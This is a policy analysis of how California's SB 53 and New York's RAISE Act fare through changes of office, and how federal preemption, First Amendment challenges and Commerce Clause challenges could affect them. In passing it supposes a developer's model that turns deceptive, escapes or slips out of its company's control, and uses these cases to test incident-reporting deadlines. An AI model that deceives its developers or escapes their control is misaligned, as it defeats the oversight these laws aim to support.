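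Becerra became much more specific after he won. When Newsom's administration published its report on 18 November, he called it "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would work with the Legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He also said that trust comes from verification, "not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). That article comes from Newsom's office, which had good reason to choose favorable quotations, but Becerra will still find it awkward to go back on his own words.

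His September promise may matter more for SB 53 itself. The Legislature would have to approve new standards, and writing them could take a year or more. In his first week, Becerra can give Cal OES enough staff to read the filings it receives, though the Attorney General would still decide on penalties.

The same article quotes an advocate who thinks Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if the proposals become law. That is an exaggeration, but Newsom would get much of the credit for a law based on his report, even if Becerra did the work of passing it. This makes a handover harder because Becerra has more to gain from a bill that is visibly his own, and the phrase "build on" allows him to propose one.

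#### The special session

Newsom first tried to get legislation passed before he left office. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted it and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, had urged him to call a special session or use his existing powers.

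His plan was very hard to carry out in a regular session. The new Legislature meets on 7 December. Under the state constitution, a committee can't act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house votes to waive the wait. Without a waiver, a bill introduced that day would have to wait until 7 January, three days after Newsom's term ends. The waiting period doesn't apply in a special session, which the governor can call on a subject he chooses.

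By 1 December Newsom seemed to accept that he had run out of time. He told a Politico event that a special session would be ideal, but the decision to call one will more likely fall to Becerra, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Becerra hasn't said publicly whether he would call one, and his spokesperson didn't immediately respond to the question.

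A special session would also bring the new rules into force sooner, though not as soon as the article suggests. Under the constitution, most laws passed in a special session take effect on the 91st day after it ends, unless two-thirds of each house declares them urgent. If Becerra called a session in January and it ended on 31 January, its laws would take effect on 2 May 2027. The 48-hour deadline would cover the imaginary company that discovers its deceptive model on 10 May, whereas an ordinary bill from the regular session would take effect too late to do so.

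There are good reasons not to hurry. The RAISE Act and SB 53 both changed a great deal in their last weeks, and the problems with California's definition became clear only after a year of incidents. A session of a few weeks would give opponents less time to weaken a bill, but also give everyone less time to notice its mistakes. Those mistakes can delay a law for a long time, as one ambiguous sentence did with Section 1504.

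#### An order for laws that don't exist yet

Newsom's fallback was another executive order, which he planned to issue in the week of 7 December. It would "fast-track" agencies' preparations for AI laws that he thought could pass in the next few months. It is unconfirmed whether he has issued the order. When asked if he was trying to influence the next administration, he bristled and said he was doing his job.

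Becerra could revoke the order on his first day, and if the bills fail there will be nothing to implement. But revoking the order wouldn't undo work that officials have already done. If Cal OES drafts a new incident form in December and plans who will read it, Becerra's staff will find it easier to use the plan than to start again. This is a mild version of what McCubbins and colleagues described, and it is hard to object to because the new governor can still make every choice, though with fewer excuses for delay.

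Newsom's September order has a firmer basis because it concerns laws he has already signed. The order directed the Government Operations Agency to speed up SB 813, on auditing standards, and AB 1405, on a register of auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework directed by the agency, in effect from 1 January. The description doesn't mention the seven-member commission in the June version of the bill, so it is unconfirmed whether the signed law includes it. Either way, an agency that answers to Becerra will decide much of what the law means in practice.

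#### The next legislators

Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November report, but he didn't name them. Two senators have announced related plans. Jerry McNerney, a former member of Congress, wants to set safety standards and require evaluations, which would make his voluntary framework mandatory. Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act would also require large developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amount and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). This may be the same bill as the one on pacing, but that is unconfirmed. The public would easily understand the percentage, but the definition of safety research would matter more, because a developer could inflate its figure by counting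 the ordinary work of making a model follow instructions.

Both senators hold seats until the end of 2028, so they have two full years to pass a law and see whether it works. McNerney has also started to gain some of Wiener's standing outside California. A new group for AI evaluators asked him to give the closing remarks when it launched in front of United Nations officials in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The article also reports that about three in four Californians surveyed said the government should require testing of advanced models. A politician who takes over this subject can expect voters to approve, even if few of them choose a candidate because of it.

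Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, could also take over the mandate. She has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, a conflict of interest that her law only partly addresses. Her public concern about this problem makes her likely to come back and fix it.

None of these legislators wrote SB 53, however. They have more reason to pass new laws than to look after Wiener's, and new laws can take staff away from old ones. Cal OES might spend 2027 preparing for a wider incident definition and not read the quarterly summaries it already receives. Supporters could reduce this risk by having the new bills amend SB 53 instead of setting up a parallel system. Becker or McNerney would then have written part of the law and have a reason to ask how well the rest is working.

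In February 2026, Wiener predicted that the audit provisions could return under Newsom's successor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). They returned sooner than that, when Newsom's own administration proposed them nine months later. A new governor may still find it easier to sign a stricter bill, having never vetoed one.

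### New York keeps its governor

New York's handover is nearly the reverse of California's. Hochul stays, but the Legislature has probably lost Bores, who knows which of the state's provisions he had to fight for.

By staying in office, Hochul protects the law as she signed it. She is unlikely to restore the release ban or the wider incident definition without pressure, since her own amendments removed both. With Bores gone, that pressure will have to come from Gounardes, if he has kept his seat, or from the office's yearly reports.

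New York will also have more to hand over when Hochul does leave, because its office should have four years of filings by the end of her new term. A successor could still weaken the law through the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor nominates, but would first have to deal with a working office. In California, Becerra will inherit a newer routine with more promises to keep, so if both states' filings are in good order in 2028, California's will be the more impressive result.

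### Checklists for the two officials

The outgoing official should deal with these before the last day:

- Fill the posts that read the filings with permanent staff, and give their names to the successor's transition team. An appointee may leave with the governor.
- Write down what the law's authors gave up, who asked for it, and which parts they expected to revisit. Two pages for the relevant committee's staff would do.
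- Publish the first yearly report in a form that the same staff can repeat next year.
- Finish any rule or form that the law depends on well before the election, when opponents have fewer ways to cancel it.
- Find a legislator who will stay, and let that person write the next amendment and take the credit. Wiener can still introduce a bill between 7 December and his departure, but he needs a coauthor to carry it afterwards.

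The incoming official can learn most of what matters in a few weeks:

- Ask who read the last set of confidential summaries and what they did about them. If nobody can answer, the office has a problem that a new law won't fix.
- Put the existing deadlines in the calendar before adding any. For Becerra these include the quarterly summaries and the incident report due by 1 January 2028.
- Say publicly which of the predecessor's orders will stay in force, so that agencies don't stop work while they wait to find out.
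- Read the trade groups' 2025 requests before agreeing to a "technical" amendment. Some of them will come back, including the 60 days to correct a violation.
- Tell developers, in writing, that the office still expects every filing on time, and follow up the first late one.

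## Federal preemption and court challenges

Congress can override SB 53, and a federal judge can block it if it violates the Constitution, even if Becerra staffs the office, meets every deadline and follows up on every late filing. California's legislature has no vote on either decision, no matter how many of its members still support the law.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts valid federal law above state law, and courts recognize three forms of preemption under it. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states by statute from regulating a subject, as it did for airline prices, routes and services, and largely did for emissions from new cars, according to Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. Conflict preemption applies, even without an explicit bar, when a company can't obey both the federal and state laws, or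 when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts conclude Congress left the states no room, as with the safety of nuclear power plants.

Federal preemption doesn't threaten SB 53 at the moment, because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI disclosure. Even a federal reporting law might not preempt it. If Congress gave developers 30 days to report an incident and didn't mention the states, a company could obey both laws by meeting California's 15-day deadline. A court would find a conflict only if it decided that Congress meant to guarantee companies the full 30 days.

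A president can't preempt a state statute by executive order. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and an executive order only instructs federal officials. Agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only with power that Congress has given them. A president can still tell officials to sue states or withhold certain grants, and state legislators may weaken a law to avoid either.

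### The federal record since 2025

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The moratorium would probably have blocked SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later. Some of the 99 senators may still have supported preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove the moratorium, later drafted a bill that generally follows the White House's priorities for a national AI law, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

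President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money not spent on building networks. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes its founding memo, which outlined plans to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal.

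No state is confirmed to have lost broadband money under the order, and neither the task force nor any company is confirmed to have sued to challenge SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The federal government has pressured two other states, though, and both legislatures gave way before a judge ruled.

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a transparency law with the same 10^26 threshold as California's. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling it "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force and would probably have influenced Democrats in Sacramento much less.

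On 9 April, xAI sued to block Colorado's SB 24-205, a law on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later, claiming that the law authorized discrimination by race and sex (National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026)). Governor Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice on 14 May. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that no court had ruled by then. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but Polis had been asking them to revise the law since 2024. The department couldn't easily reuse its discrimination argument against California's SB 53, because that law doesn't mention race or sex.

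On 20 March 2026, the White House published legislative recommendations that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the recommendations are not binding. In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

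In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while stopping states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Their formal bill, the FRONTIER Act of 23 July, would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That is narrower than the draft, but those three subjects cover nearly everything in SB 53.

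On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An agreement like this can't preempt state laws, but companies may still cite it as proof that those laws are unnecessary.

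The November election gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can now block any bill that only overrides state laws. But to pass a bill of their own, they need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 67 senators and 290 members of a full House, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. If the parties don't compromise, the state laws remain in force.

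A compromise is possible, because Democrats want federal safety rules and many Republicans want one national standard. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preempt only weaker state rules, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. According to AP, lawmakers still hadn't settled as of 4 December whether federal rules should displace state ones.

### The First Amendment

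A company that opposes SB 53 could ask a federal judge to block the law as compelled speech, without waiting for Congress or the task force to act. xAI has already sued over AB 2013, the California law on training-data summaries, arguing that it forces the company to speak and takes its trade secrets without compensation. The outcome of that suit is unconfirmed.

When a law requires someone to say something, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail. The Supreme Court created an easier test for business disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial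 information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has also allowed disclosures meant to protect health and safety.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court limited the reach of the easier test. The defendant was Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general and now its governor-elect. The state had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that California offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that the notice probably violated the First Amendment, because it concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion was a controversial subject. But the majority said it wasn't questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

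Opponents of SB 53 would rely most on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and similar categories. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on contested political subjects. The state settled the following year and agreed not to enforce that part of the law. A disclosure law that lets a company choose its own policy can still fail if it makes the company explain that policy in terms it would rather avoid.

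The framework that SB 53 requires a company to publish falls somewhere between a restaurant's posted hygiene grade and a report on hate speech. Much of it is factual. For example, the state can ask whether a company restricts access to its unreleased models. But the law also requires the company to publish how it assesses the chance that its product will contribute to more than 50 deaths, and serious people disagree about whether such assessments mean anything. A company that thinks the idea is alarmist could argue that California is making it endorse the idea in public.

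California can reasonably reply that the framework covers the hazards of a company's own product, not anyone's political views, and that the company sets its own thresholds, so no official writes its message. This is probably enough to defend the factual parts. The risk summaries are more vulnerable, and a judge could block them while leaving the rest of the law in place.

A requirement to file confidential incident reports should be easier to defend, since each report covers mostly the basic facts of one event. Airlines, drug makers and employers have sent similar reports to regulators for decades. The requirement also doesn't force a company to deliver a message to its customers, and that kind of compulsion was much of what troubled the Court in *NIFLA*.

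Keeping reports confidential doesn't fully protect a reporting law from a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Businesses had to give the assessments on request to the Attorney General, who had to keep them confidential. The court still held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made businesses form and write down opinions about harmful content. SB 53's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use resemble those assessments more than its incident reports do. But the summaries cover dangerous behavior by software rather than what children should read, and a court may well give that difference more weight than the resemblance.

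Because New York and Illinois copied SB 53, these duties have some protection from court challenges. A Ninth Circuit ruling against California's law wouldn't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to different circuits. Companies might then stop filing in California but still publish much the same framework for the other two states. A Supreme Court ruling would apply to all three.

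A lawsuit can delay a law for years even if it fails. Wiener passed California's net neutrality law after what he called a "brutal fight" with telecom companies, according to Mission Local (2026). The Justice Department sued on the day the governor signed it in 2018, and California agreed not to enforce the law while related litigation continued. The department dropped its case in 2021 and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law the next year, but enforcement began more than two years late. SB 53 is already in force, so a challenger would now need a judge to block it.

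### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has done nothing, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. It forbids states to favor their own businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

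In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court weakened this kind of challenge to state laws. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Farmers in Iowa had to rebuild barns or lose the California market. All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is almost automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere, and a majority upheld the dismissal of the challenge. The justices disagreed about how to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so the *Pike* test survives in an uncertain form.

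SB 53's requirement that large developers publish a safety framework should easily survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law that in effect required pork producers in states such as Iowa to build new barns. SB 53 treats companies from every state alike, and writing a framework costs a large developer much less than changing how it builds a model. A developer can publish one framework online for the whole country.

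Incident reports are slightly more vulnerable here, though they are the safer filing under the First Amendment. A company may have to report the same event to three states on different deadlines, even if the event has nothing to do with some of them. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, but SB 53 has no such clause. A Texas company that lost control of an internal model in a Texas data center could reasonably object to reporting it to California. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so this weakness would come up only in an unusual case.

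### One rule or many

One argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with different state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that inconsistent state rules fall hardest on smaller businesses and could drive some services out of a state altogether. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which passed in 2025 alone, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million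 in revenue.

The argument from national interest is better. An escaped model could cause harm outside California, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and security clearances that Cal OES lacks. Fiefia, who defends state regulation, agrees that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. California applied similar reasoning on a smaller scale in SB 53, which bars its cities and counties from writing new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

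The three state laws share most of their text. Opponents of federal preemption usually argue that states can try different rules and copy the ones that work, but these states have tried fairly few differences so far. The provisions Congress could learn from are New York's funded office and Illinois's audit, and neither has been running long enough. The shared text also weakens the case for preemption, because companies already face nearly uniform rules.

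A weak federal standard that bars states from going further is a more serious danger, because Congress legislates slowly and only Congress could fix a mistake. SB 53's definition of an incident looked reasonable in September 2025 but did not cover the most important events of the following summer. California can correct it in 2027, but if the definition were in a federal statute that preempted state law, correcting it would require both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. A national rule would also depend on one administration to enforce it, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

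A federal floor, under which states may demand more but not less, avoids most of this. But it gives companies little of the uniformity they want, so they have less reason to support it. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, has said he would reject a bill that makes the federal standard a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Alan Butler, EPIC's director, has suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Under that approach, companies would have one demanding standard to follow, and states would have less reason to write their own.

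### Survival or displacement?

SB 53 includes a way for developers to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. Cal OES may adopt a regulation naming a federal law, rule or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then tell the office that it intends to follow the federal standard. It meets the state duty as long as it does so, and violates SB 53 if it does not. Cal OES must withdraw the regulation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

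The clause doesn't require the federal government to pass the reports on to California. Suppose Cal OES had accepted a federal 15-day rule before the imaginary company found its deceptive model on 10 May 2027. The company could have reported to the federal government by 25 May and sent California nothing. The Attorney General could still have sued over a missing report, but he would have had to learn about it from the federal government, a whistleblower or a journalist.

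Cal OES would also have to judge whether a federal reporting requirement is equivalent to California's. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, the same deadline as California's. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Cal OES could hardly call it equivalent for a model that a company uses only internally.

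SB 53 allows compliance with a federal law to replace compliance with the state requirement only for incident reports. Developers would still have to produce the framework, the transparency report and the quarterly risk summaries unless Congress preempted those requirements. So if Congress copied SB 53 word for word, the effect on California would depend on the federal act's provisions on state law.

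| What Congress passes | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A copy that doesn't mention state law | Stays in force; Cal OES may accept federal incident reports in place of its own |
| A copy that bars states from regulating the same subject | Loses its force; the same duties continue under federal enforcement |
| The three-year freeze in the June 2026 draft | Unenforceable for three years, probably including the framework |
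| The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July | Depends on what "new substantive obligations" means |
| Trahan's November outline | Stronger parts stay; weaker parts give way |

The word "new" in the July bill could cause years of litigation. If it refers to obligations that states create after the federal act passes, SB 53 would survive, but California couldn't add the 48-hour reports or independent testing that Newsom's advisers proposed. The law would then become obsolete even though its text remained in force. If "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements, the bill could preempt much of SB 53 at once. The bill would still allow California's own purchasing rules and laws that apply to every business, which probably include the nuisance and unfair competition laws behind Bonta's suit against OpenAI.

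Trahan's outline raises a different problem because someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Her revised bill would widen incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues, so it would probably preempt SB 53's narrow definition. SB 53's whistleblower protections might be stronger than the federal ones and remain in force. A judge who compared the laws one duty at a time could therefore keep only part of SB 53, while a judge who compared them as a whole might keep all of it or none.

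If Congress replaced SB 53 with a federal law that had the same requirements, SB 53 would lose its legal force, but the public might still get the same documents. That would depend on whether companies obeyed the federal law. A state attorney general may be more willing to sue an AI company than an administration that has spent a year trying to free the industry from state rules. California would lose much less if Congress let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as it has done with some consumer protection laws.

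### What Wiener wants from Congress

Scott Wiener's campaign platform, *AI That Benefits Everyone*, calls for something close to a federal SB 53. It proposes that the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to federal authorities, and says these rules must "build on" the California law. Developers would also have to publish complete model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. They could redact real trade secrets, but a federal regulator could read the redacted parts.

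Beyond disclosure, the platform includes minimum safety standards, independent checks that companies meet them, steep fines, and court orders to halt development at companies that repeatedly and willfully break the rules. By December, Wiener wanted more. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reports that he asked Congress to act within its first 100 days, or by about mid-April 2027. He wants it to block AI systems from improving themselves until strong safeguards exist, if they ever do, and to cap the computing power used for research and training.

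Wiener's statements on preemption would allow him to support a strong federal floor that replaces the weaker parts of SB 53. In May he said that in an ideal world the country would have federal AI standards. In February he complained that Republicans wanted to stop the states from acting although Congress had passed nothing itself (Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026)). After his election he said that he opposed "broad" preemption, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

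He will have far less power over the result than he had in Sacramento. He will be a new member among 435. He hopes for a seat on a select committee on AI, but it may never exist because some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic, also supported his campaign with more than $3 million, so opponents can accuse him of writing rules that suit one company. He rejects this and says the group backed him because he was the first legislator to pass such a law.

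Wiener's priorities may also work against SB 53. Trump and the industry want preemption, and a member of Congress who thinks the country has months to prevent a disaster might reasonably accept some preemption in return for a regulator and a limit on self-improving AI. If the revised FRONTIER Act reaches the House floor, Wiener may vote on whether to replace his own definition of a critical safety incident, and he would have good reason to support the change.
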